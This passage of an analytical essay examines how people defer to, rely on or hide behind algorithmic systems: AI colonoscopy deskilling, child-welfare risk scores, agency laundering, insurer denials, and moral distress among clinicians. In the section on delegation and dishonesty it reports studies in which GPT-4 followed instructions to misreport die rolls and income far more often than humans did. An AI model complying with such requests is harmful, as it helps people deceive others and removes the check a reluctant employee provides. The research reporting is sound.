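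Budzyń and colleagues suggest that constant AI support may make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, but they did not measure any of these. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them look for polyps. Three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill, so a change in attention is more plausible.

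The centres also became busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have been more tired or hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent examining each bowel.

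Another result makes it harder to separate deskilling from other causes. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, lower than their rate before the software arrived, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Perhaps they had become careless even when using the software, which only partly made up for this. But a heavier workload or a change in patients could have lowered the detection rates both with and without AI. It is also unclear how much harm the drop did, because the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

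Some doctors object to the word "deskilling". In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a "skill reallocation" in which doctors stop practising a task that software does reliably and pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is off or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call the study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better trials.

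A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

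| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's results differed significantly before and after using AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Reduced attention could therefore be temporary and disappear once people no longer expect help. Some inexperienced doctors performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small loss or gain in that group.

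A Japanese study makes this explanation less certain. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) examined a centre that had AI in only half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, general improvement during that time could have hidden some harm from the software. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

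### Child-welfare screeners under pressure to agree

Field research shows how passivity might begin in people who still have the skill and attention to notice mistakes. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed staff who used the risk tool at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. These workers knew little about how the tool produced its scores and had to guess which details of a case had raised or lowered them. They also felt pressure not to disagree with the tool too often.

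The county had reason to want them to take the scores seriously. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that a family's records can contain hundreds of pieces of data, which are hard to use systematically during a call without a score to summarise them.

Pressure to keep the number of overrides low, unlike a penalty for one wrong override, gives professionals a reason to ration their disagreements. Suppose a screener thinks ten scores in a month are wrong but believes managers will tolerate only three overrides. The sensible choice is to override the three scores that would do the most harm if followed. The screener then accepts the other seven despite doubting them, and a manager who looks only at the records could mistake this for agreement or indifference.

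Screeners at the hotline had often gone against the tool in the earlier decisions that De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed. Their accounts to Kawakami and colleagues fit fear or deliberate restraint better than helplessness, because the screeners still had opinions about individual cases and sometimes acted on them.

### Reviewing AI output all day

Generative AI has given many more people the job of checking a machine's work. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth distinguishes between having too much output to check and having so little reason to intervene that attention fades. The same reviewer can face both problems on the same day. In Karasek's terms, the first resembles a high-strain job if reviewers cannot control the flow of work, and the second resembles a passive job.

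Hallsworth cites a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers who used AI. Those who had to oversee AI closely reported 12 percent more mental fatigue. Some described mental fog, slower decisions and headaches. People who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt better, so the strain seems to come from supervising AI rather than from using it. But this is only a correlation, and people with the most AI output to check may also have the most demanding jobs.

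Organisations told Tate and Yang in 2026 that someone using AI can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on an unfamiliar subject, and that an expert must then spend hours correcting it (*‘Like drinking from a firehose’*). Tate and Yang estimate that a document's author once did about 80 percent of the work and its reviewer 20 percent, and that these shares have now reversed.

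If a report takes half an hour to generate and three hours to review, one person generating reports full time can keep six reviewers busy. An organisation with only one reviewer must generate reports more slowly, let the queue grow or accept less careful checks. Tate and Yang found that reviewers who could not keep up sometimes "let it go". These reviewers had the authority to reject a report and probably the knowledge to find its errors, but they lacked the time.

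Tate and Yang also heard of burnout and high turnover among reviewers, but give no figures. They warn that organisations may replace departing experts with junior staff, who are more inclined to trust AI output and approve it quickly. Reviews could then become less careful even if no individual reviewer became more passive.

### Telling helplessness from other causes

Someone who never overrides a system may be helpless, tired, afraid or out of practice. They may also be deferring rationally, because the system is usually right or because an override is unlikely to work. A record with no overrides is consistent with any of these causes. To tell them apart, a researcher could change one condition at a time and see whether the person starts to intervene again.

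| Cause | Would the person see the error if asked to look? | What should bring intervention back |
|---|---|---|
| Helplessness | Usually | Several successful overrides, since one may not be enough |
| Fatigue | Less reliably as the shift goes on | Rest or fewer cases |
| Rational deference | Usually, if the error is visible | Good evidence that the system is wrong or that overrides now work |
| Fear | Yes | Protection from punishment |
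| Lost skill | Often not | Practice without the system |

Helplessness and rational deference are the hardest to separate, because in both cases the person may have learned from real failures. Maier and Seligman found that helpless animals and people often had difficulty learning that an action worked, even after it had succeeded, which suggests a way to tell the two apart. If the debt team started accepting good objections, an officer who had been deferring rationally should begin to object again soon after learning of the change, while a helpless officer should respond much more slowly to the same evidence.

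An office simulation could adapt the three-group design from 1967. In one group, an officer's justified objections would lead to corrections. Each officer in a second group would see the same number of corrections as a partner in the first, but at times unrelated to their objections. A third group would skip this stage. All three would then use a new system in which objections worked, with the same workload and no penalties. If only the second group were slow to object, and remained slow after its first successes, helplessness would be the best explanation.

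None of the workplace studies did this. The Polish colonoscopy data cannot separate reduced attention from fatigue. The Norwegian trial tests for lasting loss of skill but not for helplessness, since the doctors could always overrule the software. The Boston Consulting Group survey measured fatigue but did not test whether rest made people intervene more. In the drone simulation by Faas and colleagues, volunteers rarely rejected the only action available to them, but rejecting it would not have helped.

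Laboratory experiments also miss much of what might make professionals passive. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) notes that most studies of people working with AI are isolated trials in laboratories or on crowdsourcing sites, and argues for observing how organisational pressure, limited time and scarce resources affect decisions. Kawakami and colleagues did this in their fieldwork. Testimony from staff who stopped questioning automated debts can also reveal what they feared or had given up on. But people may find it easier to say that objecting was pointless than to admit that they were afraid, so researchers would still need to observe what they do once objecting is safe and effective.

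## Using a system to justify a decision already made

Some officers let a system's output stand because they have given up objecting, but others may welcome it because it supports something they already wanted to do. For example, a benefits officer might decide during a phone call that a claimant is lying, then find a fraud flag on the claimant's file, stop the payment and record the flag as the reason.

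This is legitimising use, because the officer cites the flag to justify a decision made on other grounds. Even if the flag is correct and the claimant is lying, the officer has recorded a reason that played no part in the decision, so anyone who reviews the case will examine the flag instead of the phone call.

### What a different output would have changed

A reviewer can identify legitimising use by asking what the officer would have done if the system had cleared the claimant. If the officer would still have stopped the payment and defended the decision on other grounds, such as the claimant's evasive answers, the flag was only a justification.

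This test misses people who need support before they dare to act. Without the flag, a cautious officer might have continued the payment despite believing that the claimant was lying. The flag changed the officer's decision by giving the officer a way to justify it, but the officer's belief stayed the same. The table lists this case and three others that an observer could confuse with it.

| The officer's position | What happens if the system clears the claimant |
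|---|---|
| Honest reliance | The officer becomes less suspicious and may continue the payment |
| Legitimising a decision already made | The officer stops the payment and cites something else |
| Legitimising a decision that needs cover | The officer continues the payment but still wants to stop it |
| Self-deception | The officer stops the payment and sincerely believes the system missed something |
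| Cynicism | The officer continues the payment and doesn't care whether that is right |

Self-deception is hard to detect, even for the person doing it. An officer who already suspects fraud may treat a flag from the software as strong evidence and a clearance as proof that the software misses clever fraud. The officer can honestly say they considered the output, although no output would have changed their mind.

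Cynicism, meaning no longer caring about the work or the people it affects, can be a symptom of burnout. A cynical officer may write "flagged by the system" on every file because it is the quickest way to close a case. The officer has no decision of their own to justify and would accept the opposite output just as readily.

Researchers can't rerun a real case with a different output, but they can compare similar cases that received different outputs, or check whether people treat the same output differently depending on whom it concerns.

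### Agency laundering

Organisations can also use a system to hide their part in a decision. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, compare this to money laundering, in which criminals mix illegal cash with legal income to hide the source of the illegal cash. In their example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so. To avoid a fight, the chair appoints a committee of people who are certain to abolish it, then tells angry colleagues that the committee made the decision.

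One of their real cases is the Houston school district, which used software called EVAAS to judge teachers by their pupils' test results. The district dismissed teachers whom the scores marked as ineffective. Rubel and colleagues set five conditions for agency laundering and argue that the district met them all:

1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of decisions. As an employer, the district was responsible for hiring, promoting and firing teachers.
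2. The agent gives a process, person or organisation a causal role in that area. The district did this by using EVAAS scores in its personnel decisions.
3. The agent attributes morally relevant qualities to that process, such as neutrality or reliability. The district said that EVAAS reliably measured pupils' progress.
4. The agent thereby obscures how much it caused the outcome itself. By defending EVAAS as a measure of progress, the district drew attention away from its choice to fire teachers over results they only partly influenced. The American Statistical Association had pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on test scores.
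5. The agent therefore fails to account properly for decisions it is responsible for. The district told teachers that they were losing their jobs for being ineffective, which the scores could not establish.

The teachers also had no practical way to check their scores. Each score depended on so many others that recalculating one meant recalculating them all, at great cost.

Rubel and colleagues use a second department chair to explain the fifth condition. This chair also expects a committee to abolish the subject, but appoints one because of a belief in democratic decisions. The first four conditions may still hold, but this chair has to account only for the choice to let a committee decide, and everyone can see that choice.

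They also discuss a court case that they think avoided laundering. In sentencing a man named Loomis, a Wisconsin judge mentioned Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, along with his conduct and history. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It required judges who use such scores to also give independent reasons, and barred them from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

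That rule makes it harder for a court to avoid responsibility by pointing to a score, but it does less to stop a judge from using the score to justify a sentence already chosen. The judge can simply list the score alongside several other factors. Rubel and colleagues also recognise the opposite danger, that a judge might invent other reasons for a conclusion that came from COMPAS.

They leave open whether agency laundering has to be intentional. Houston's managers could have met all five conditions while believing in the scores, so showing that an organisation fits the definition doesn't prove that it introduced the software to escape blame.

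### Letting a machine cheat

Experiments provide better evidence of intent when researchers know both the truth and what people gain by misreporting it. In 2025, Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published 13 studies in *Nature* with more than 8,000 participants. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes the main task, in which people saw the result of a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Some reported the number themselves, and others had a machine report it.

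| How people reported the die roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Trained the machine on data from an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest player | Around half |
| Set a goal on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

People were less honest when they handed reporting over to a system, even when they had to spell out each lie, so delegating made a difference by itself. Their honesty fell much further when they could ask for profit without mentioning a lie.

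The interfaces differed in more than vagueness, however. If only the "maximize accuracy" end of the seven-point scale counted as honest, random clicking would make 14 percent of participants appear honest, which is about the rate in the table. But people were clearly not clicking at random, because between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated as much as possible. They made up at least 28 percent of everyone who used the scale, while random clicking would have put only 14 percent at that end.

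The researchers also asked people to write instructions for either a human or a language model, and found some evidence that people asked the model for more dishonesty. Other participants then acted as the human agents. When the instructions asked for complete dishonesty about the die roll, 42 percent of the humans complied, compared with 93 percent for GPT-4. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26 percent for humans and 61 percent for GPT-4. Newer models may behave differently, but the comparison suggests that automation can remove a safeguard, because a manager who wants a false result may otherwise have to persuade a reluctant employee, who could refuse or tell someone.

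These studies show intent more clearly than most research on the subject, because participants knew the true number and chose an arrangement that paid them for false ones. The studies show that people will let a machine do something they would avoid doing themselves. But nobody asked participants to defend the result afterwards, so the studies can't establish whether people will then cite the machine as an excuse.

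### Letting an algorithm choose whom to dismiss

If people delegate to avoid blame, they should be more eager to delegate unpleasant decisions than pleasant ones. In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) tested this on 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany. Participants imagined they were the chief information officer of a large company and predicted the future performance of ten software engineers. Half were told that the engineers with the best scores would be promoted, and the other half were told that those with the worst scores would lose their jobs.

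Before making any predictions, participants could choose to use an algorithm's forecasts instead of their own. Some had first seen it make ten practice predictions. Overall, 66 people (23 percent) chose the algorithm.

| Decision | Chose the algorithm without seeing it perform | Chose the algorithm after seeing it perform |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 22 of 77 (28.6%) | 6 of 59 (10.2%) |
| Dismissal | 25 of 81 (30.9%) | 13 of 71 (18.3%) |

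People delegated dismissals 4.4 percentage points more often than promotions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract calls this a "tendency", but the data are also compatible with no effect or a small one in the opposite direction. Seeing the algorithm perform lowered the share who used it by 15 percentage points. Its average error was about 20 points on a 100-point scale, almost the same as the participants' own, so they had little reason to think they could do better.

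The experiment was a weak test of blame avoidance. Nobody lost a job, so there were no dismissed employees to complain, and participants could win a gift voucher for accurate predictions. A manager who has to face the person they are firing might value being able to blame the algorithm much more. Participants also had to choose whether to use the algorithm before seeing its forecasts for the engineers, so they could not have chosen it for agreeing with them.

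### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Selective adherence means following a system's advice only when it fits what one already believes. Two public administration scholars looked for it in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

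In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

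The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, or the second experiment's effect may have been due to chance.

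Selective adherence could hide unequal treatment from an audit of the software. Suppose a tool flags 40 of 100 claimants in each of two ethnic groups. Officers investigate 36 of the flagged claimants in the first group but only 24 in the second. They can cite a flag to justify each of the 60 investigations, and an audit of the software would find that it flagged both groups at the same rate. To find the disparity, an auditor would have to look at the flags that officers ignored.

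Even where selective adherence occurs, it does not show an intent to justify a decision already made. Someone who believes a stereotype may sincerely find a prediction more convincing when it matches that stereotype. Self-deception explains the second experiment's results at least as well as deliberate justification does. Expert advice also had much the same effect, so an algorithm may be only one of several ways to support a prejudice.

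### Judges and risk scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies and sex offences. For nonviolent offenders, a low enough score came with a recommendation against jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose scores fell just above or just below the cut-off.

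Defendants who barely qualified for a recommendation of leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so these differences approximate the effect of the recommendation itself. Judges who had already decided and only wanted a reason to put on record would have treated both groups alike, so the recommendation did change some decisions. The comparison cannot show whether it changed judges' minds or gave judges who already favoured leniency some protection from blame.

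Judges still used a lot of discretion. Fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to jail or prison received one. Judges were especially lenient with young defendants, whose age gave them high scores. Relative to older defendants, the reform raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points and their sentence length by 12 percent. The researchers' simulations suggest that full compliance would have raised them by 15 percentage points and 53 percent.

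This departure from the scores is probably the opposite of using a score to justify a decision already made. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, so judges could openly reject a high score on that ground. The published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), describes the overall pattern of departures as "suggestive of alternative objectives". Judges may have understood the prediction but disagreed about the purpose of a sentence.

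The results by race are more troubling, though less certain. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores affected racial disparities across the state, but could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where the recommendations seemed to have the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores.

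Judges were more willing to act on a high score when the defendant was Black, which looks like selective adherence. But judges also had information about each case that the score didn't include, and some of it could explain the difference. The researchers did not observe the judges' motives.

In Virginia, judges could use sex offenders' risk scores only to justify longer sentences. People just above a cut-off received sentences 34 percent longer than people just below it, yet average sentences for sex offenders fell after courts began using the tool. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political protection for being lenient. In interviews, many judges said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

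Stevenson and Doleac are less convinced that the scores led judges to see many sex offenders as less dangerous than before, because the tool ranked offenders without estimating how likely any of them were to reoffend. However, the desire for protection from blame doesn't fully explain how Virginia judges used the scores. They seemed to use nonviolent offenders' scores less over time. If they had valued those scores mainly as protection, they would have had a reason to keep using them even if they learned nothing from them.

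### Unequal use of a lenient recommendation

Albright argued that a recommendation of leniency gave Kentucky judges cover for granting bail without money, based on the rise in lenient decisions after the 2011 law. The tool behind the recommendation was simple enough to work out by hand. It added up points from 12 questions about matters such as past convictions and missed court dates, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). Judges saw only the resulting risk category, not the total. Defendants with 13 points received a recommendation of leniency, while those with 14 received no recommendation.

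Judges rejected the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. One interpretation is that judges already wanted to release more of the white defendants, and the recommendation made it safer for them to do so. But the judges also received details of the alleged incident, and differences in those details could have affected their decisions.

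The result is consistent with judges using the recommendation to justify decisions they had already made, but does not prove that they did. To establish that, researchers would need to know how the judges felt about each defendant before seeing the recommendation.

Removing a recommendation may have a similarly large effect. Albright cites Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not account for the whole fall.

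### Insurance denials at Cigna and UnitedHealth

Judges can usually reject a score without asking permission, but employees of a company may have much less freedom and still have to defend its decisions, as allegations against two US health insurers illustrate.

In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna were rejecting claims in batches without opening the patients' files. A system called PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna accepted the test or procedure. If it wasn't, a company doctor could sign the denial along with many others. Over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

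Cigna disputed the report. The company said PxDx matched codes and did not use artificial intelligence. It also said the system helped doctors get paid faster for routine procedures, and did not deny anyone care because it ran only after treatment. But a patient whose claim Cigna denied could still have to pay the bill.

Later in 2023, STAT reported on naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that managed care for older patients on private Medicare plans. Its software, nH Predict, estimated how long a patient would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Managers first told staff to keep stays within 3 percent of the prediction, and later within 1 percent. For a single stay predicted to last 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours, so staff who thought a patient was recovering slowly would have had almost no room to extend the stay.

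UnitedHealth replied that it did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. The company described the tool as a guide that helped staff tell families and care providers what a patient might need, and said coverage depended on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

Patients or their families sued both companies in 2023. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that more than 90 percent of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. If so, the 90 percent figure is a poor estimate of the share of all denials that were wrong, because patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal. The figures still suggest that some wrong denials stood because so few patients appealed.

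In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith proceed. The following month, a federal judge in California allowed part of the case against Cigna to continue. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true.

### The manager's cover and the employee's signature

A doctor who signs a denial in 1.2 seconds has hardly made a decision, unlike the benefits officer at the start, who made one and found a justification for it. If the reports are accurate, the doctor's signature mainly helps the company, which can tell patients and regulators that a physician reviewed the claim.

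A manager can deflect responsibility for a denial by telling staff that the system recommended it and telling outsiders that a qualified person approved it. Rubel and colleagues note that a human in the loop can launder agency just as well as a machine can. In the Cigna case, they would ask whether the signatures made the company's own rule look like an individual medical judgement, and so prevented patients from asking the company to defend the rule.

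The employee gains much less from the arrangement. Suppose nH Predict estimates 20 days of care, a case manager thinks the patient needs 25, and a strict target makes it risky to say so. The case manager has a refusal deficit, meaning they can't safely reject the output. If they cite the prediction as the reason to end care, they are justifying a decision they disagree with.

Employees are sometimes at fault too. A doctor who has time to open the files but signs claims in batches to finish early shares responsibility for the resulting mistakes. The number of seconds spent on each claim doesn't show whether a doctor chose to rush or had a manager who allowed no time for a proper review.

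Patients may blame the employee in either case. Maasland and Weißmüller cite experiments by Bartling and Fischbacher, and by Oexl and Grossman, in which people harmed by a decision blamed whoever carried it out instead of the person who made it. They also cite a study by Erat in which people had a subordinate lie for them to avoid responsibility for the lie. A manager who wants to avoid blame might therefore prefer a letter signed by an employee to an unsigned automated one.

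If STAT's report is correct, the 1 percent target is good evidence that managers intended staff to stay close to the predictions, but not that managers thought the predictions were too short. They might have trusted the software more than they trusted their staff, which would be overconfidence rather than legitimising use.

How a company treated long predictions would help to settle whether its managers sincerely trusted the tool or used it to justify a decision already made. If they trusted it, they should have pressed staff just as hard to extend a stay when the prediction was longer than expected. If they enforced only the predictions that saved money, or knew from successful appeals that patients often needed more time, the second explanation would be much better.

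## Shame and moral distress over harms one could not prevent

A case manager who ends a patient's care early to stay close to a prediction, or a doctor who trusted software and gave the wrong treatment, may still be thinking about the patient months later.

Suppose the sepsis doctor follows the software's recommendation to give more fluid. The recommendation is wrong, fluid collects in the patient's lungs, and the patient dies. Nothing at the bedside pointed to a mistake, and the doctor could not see how the software had reached its answer.

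### Guilt, shame and agent-regret

Psychologists commonly define guilt as condemning something one did ("I gave the wrong dose") and shame as condemning oneself ("I am a dangerous doctor"), though many people feel both. June Tangney and others have found that guilt tends to go with a wish to confess or repair the damage, and shame with a wish to hide. A doctor who feels guilty might report the error so that the hospital can check other patients, while one who feels ashamed might tell nobody.

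There is a simple argument that the sepsis doctor should feel neither guilt nor shame. Guilt implies that one is to blame, and blame requires both control and knowledge. The doctor could not have known that the dose was too high, so the guilt is mistaken. Shame is even harder to justify, because one unforeseeable error is little evidence of incompetence.

The argument depends on an accurate description of the case. The doctor was free to refuse the dose, and a doctor who overlooked a patient's visible swelling, or never learned what the software leaves out, has something to feel guilty about. Knowing how the case ended can also make a mistake seem more obvious than it was, so the doctor may be a poor judge of whether they were at fault.

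In his 1976 essay *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any spectator, even one sitting beside him in the cab. Other people will rightly try to console him by saying it was not his fault, but they would have doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. A person can feel it without believing they were at fault, and it can include a wish to make amends. For example, the doctor might want to meet the patient's family while knowing that no reasonable colleague would have acted differently. On Williams's view, a doctor who blamed the software and felt nothing more would lack something.

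A critic could answer that this doctor worries us only because people who feel nothing after a death are often careless in other ways. On this view, the feeling is a sign of good character, but the doctor does not owe it to anyone. The critic might add that expecting innocent people to suffer is cruel. Williams's defenders can accept that colleagues should try to relieve the suffering, as the driver's friends do, and still think the doctor has something to regret that a bystander does not.

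Agent-regret also requires the person to have done something, as the doctor did by ordering the fluid. A benefits officer whose name a computer prints on an automatic letter may have done nothing, which would make the officer more like the spectator in the cab than the driver.

### Moral distress and moral injury

Andrew Jameton introduced the idea of moral distress in 1984 while writing about nurses. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025) quotes his definition, in which a person has judged what is right but "institutional constraints make it nearly impossible" to act on that judgement.

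By this definition, the sepsis doctor does not have moral distress, because the doctor believed the dose was right. The term would fit if the doctor thought the patient needed less fluid, but hospital rules required a senior colleague's approval to depart from the recommendation and nobody answered the phone. The doctor would then have made a moral judgement and been unable to act on it.

Jameton distinguished moral distress from a dilemma, in which a person cannot tell what is right. He thought calling nurses' problems dilemmas made them seem less serious and drew criticism away from the institutions and colleagues who stopped nurses from doing what they thought was right.

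Research on moral injury began with soldiers. Jonathan Shay, who worked with American veterans, used the term for the lasting harm that follows when a legitimate authority betrays what is right in a high-stakes situation. Brett Litz and colleagues later broadened the term to include the lasting effects of doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates a person's deepest moral beliefs.

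The table applies the five terms to the sepsis doctor.

| Term | What the doctor might think | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | "I gave the wrong dose" | Condemning an act |
| Shame | "I am a dangerous doctor" | Condemning oneself |
| Agent-regret | "It wasn't my fault, but I was the one who gave it" | Having caused the harm, with or without fault |
| Moral distress | "I knew it was too much and couldn't refuse" | A judgement that the doctor could not act on |
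| Moral injury | "I can't trust myself or this hospital any more" | Harm that lasts |

*Moral Injury Beyond Burnout* (Bornemann-Cimenti, Szilagyi and colleagues, 2026) describes three routes to moral injury. People who acted against their own standards often condemn themselves, those who witnessed a wrong may feel anger, disgust or helplessness, and those betrayed by an institution tend to lose trust in it. One case can involve all three. The doctor gave the fluid, watched the patient die, and might later learn that managers had known about the software fault.

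Researchers disagree about how broadly to define these terms. VanderWeele and colleagues define moral distress as distress from an experience that threatens a person's sense of what is good or their beliefs about right and wrong, and moral injury as the same distress when it persists. The British Medical Association (BMA) stays closer to Jameton. *Moral injury in clinical and academic medicine* (von Ungern-Sternberg, Sommerfield and Becke-Jakob, 2026) quotes the BMA's definition, in which moral injury arises when sustained moral distress impairs someone's functioning or causes longer-term psychological harm.

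A doctor who trusted the software, and whose sense of being a good doctor never recovered from that one death, has a moral injury by VanderWeele and colleagues' definition but not by the BMA's, because nobody had prevented the doctor from doing what seemed right.

### How distress might build

In the simplest account, moral distress begins with a constraint, such as a hospital approval rule that keeps a doctor from refusing a dose. The doctor may feel better once the hospital changes the rule. If nothing changes, the same thing happens with other patients, and some of the distress from each case remains when the next begins. Nursing researchers call this remaining distress moral residue.

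A hypothetical example shows why the distress left over from earlier episodes matters. If each episode adds 10 points of distress and half of the total fades before the next, the level after each episode climbs towards 20. If each episode adds only 5 points but just a tenth of the total fades, the level climbs towards 50. Minor unresolved conflicts could therefore do more harm than serious ones from which people recover.

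People may blame themselves even when they face an external constraint, partly because few constraints are absolute. The doctor could have phoned again, or refused the dose and faced the consequences. The constraint can also be partly internal. *Addressing clinician moral distress* (Palmer, Mccullough and colleagues, 2023) includes fear of repercussions and self-doubt among the things that stop clinicians from doing what they think is right. A doctor who kept quiet out of fear can easily conclude that the real problem was their own cowardice, and that judgement about the self can lead to shame.

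In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, volunteers felt about as responsible for an unavoidable crash when they could choose between two actions as when they could choose between six. A right to refuse that is hard to use might likewise leave a doctor feeling responsible without giving them much control.

Doctors are already familiar with a similar reaction to ordinary medical errors. Albert Wu introduced the term "second victim" for a clinician deeply affected by an error, since the patient is the first victim. According to *Getting by “With a Little Help From My Friends”*, such clinicians can feel guilt, remorse and sadness, which may develop into helplessness and hopelessness if nobody addresses them.

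The last step is withdrawal, silence or resignation. An ashamed doctor has a reason to avoid discussing the case, so colleagues may not learn that the software made a mistake, and may repeat it. This looks like learned passivity from the outside, but a helpless officer stays silent because speaking up seems pointless, while an ashamed doctor may expect it to help and still dread being seen.

Several studies have found that nurses with more moral distress are more likely to want to leave their jobs, but this does not show that distress is the cause. Poor staffing can cause both, and nurses who have already decided to leave may describe their work more harshly. *Moral distress or workplace recognition?* (2026), a study of Swiss nurses and midwives, warns that flaws in earlier research may have hidden the reasons for the association. As its title suggests, staff may also leave because they feel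 unappreciated.

Burnout, a state of exhaustion from prolonged stress at work, is another possible cause, and it need not involve moral conflict. An exhausted doctor may need rest and fewer patients, while a morally injured one may need the hospital to admit that something wrong happened. Von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues draw the contrast too sharply when they argue that calling distress burnout treats it as the clinician's failure, while calling it moral injury correctly treats it as the system's. Their table lists understaffing and excessive workload among the causes of burnout, and research on Karasek's model links burnout to jobs with high demands and little control.

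### What the scales measure

The Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals, a common questionnaire, lists 27 situations. *Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians* explains that respondents rate from 0 to 4 how often each situation occurs and how much it distresses them. Researchers multiply the two ratings for each situation and add up the results, giving a total between 0 and 432.

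Multiplying the frequency and distress ratings gives a lot of weight to frequency. A doctor who could not refuse to give one fatal dose might rate that situation 1 for frequency and 4 for distress, which adds only 4 points. Another doctor who finds 16 situations rare and mildly upsetting, rating each 1 for frequency and 1 for distress, gets 16 points. *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons* adds that the literature has no benchmark for a high or low total.

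*Measuring moral distress and moral injury* (Houle, Ein and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the existing scales and found that many do not separate what happened to people from how it affected them. Only three scales measured exposure alone, and only seven measured outcomes alone. The reviewers considered the Moral Injury Outcome Scale the most robust measure of moral injury. *Overestimating prevalence?* (Oelhafen, Monteverde and Trachsel, 2024) makes the same criticism of research on moral distress, arguing that mixing moral events with psychological distress undermines its validity.

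*Moral distress and moral injury among nurses in German acute inpatient care* (Mai, Seidlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 1,323 hospital nurses in which the results depended heavily on the instrument used. On a moral injury scale from 9 to 90, 68.6 percent scored at least 29, a level that earlier research had linked to problems in family, social and working life.

That threshold is low, requiring an average answer of just over 3 out of 10 on nine questions. A nurse who gave the neutral answer of 5 to every question would easily exceed it. In earlier testing, the threshold correctly identified 89 percent of people with such problems but also wrongly included 37 percent of those without them. If the same rates applied here, the true figure would be about 61 percent. The nurses also volunteered after seeing invitations from professional bodies and hospital networks, and those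 with painful experiences may have been keener to respond.

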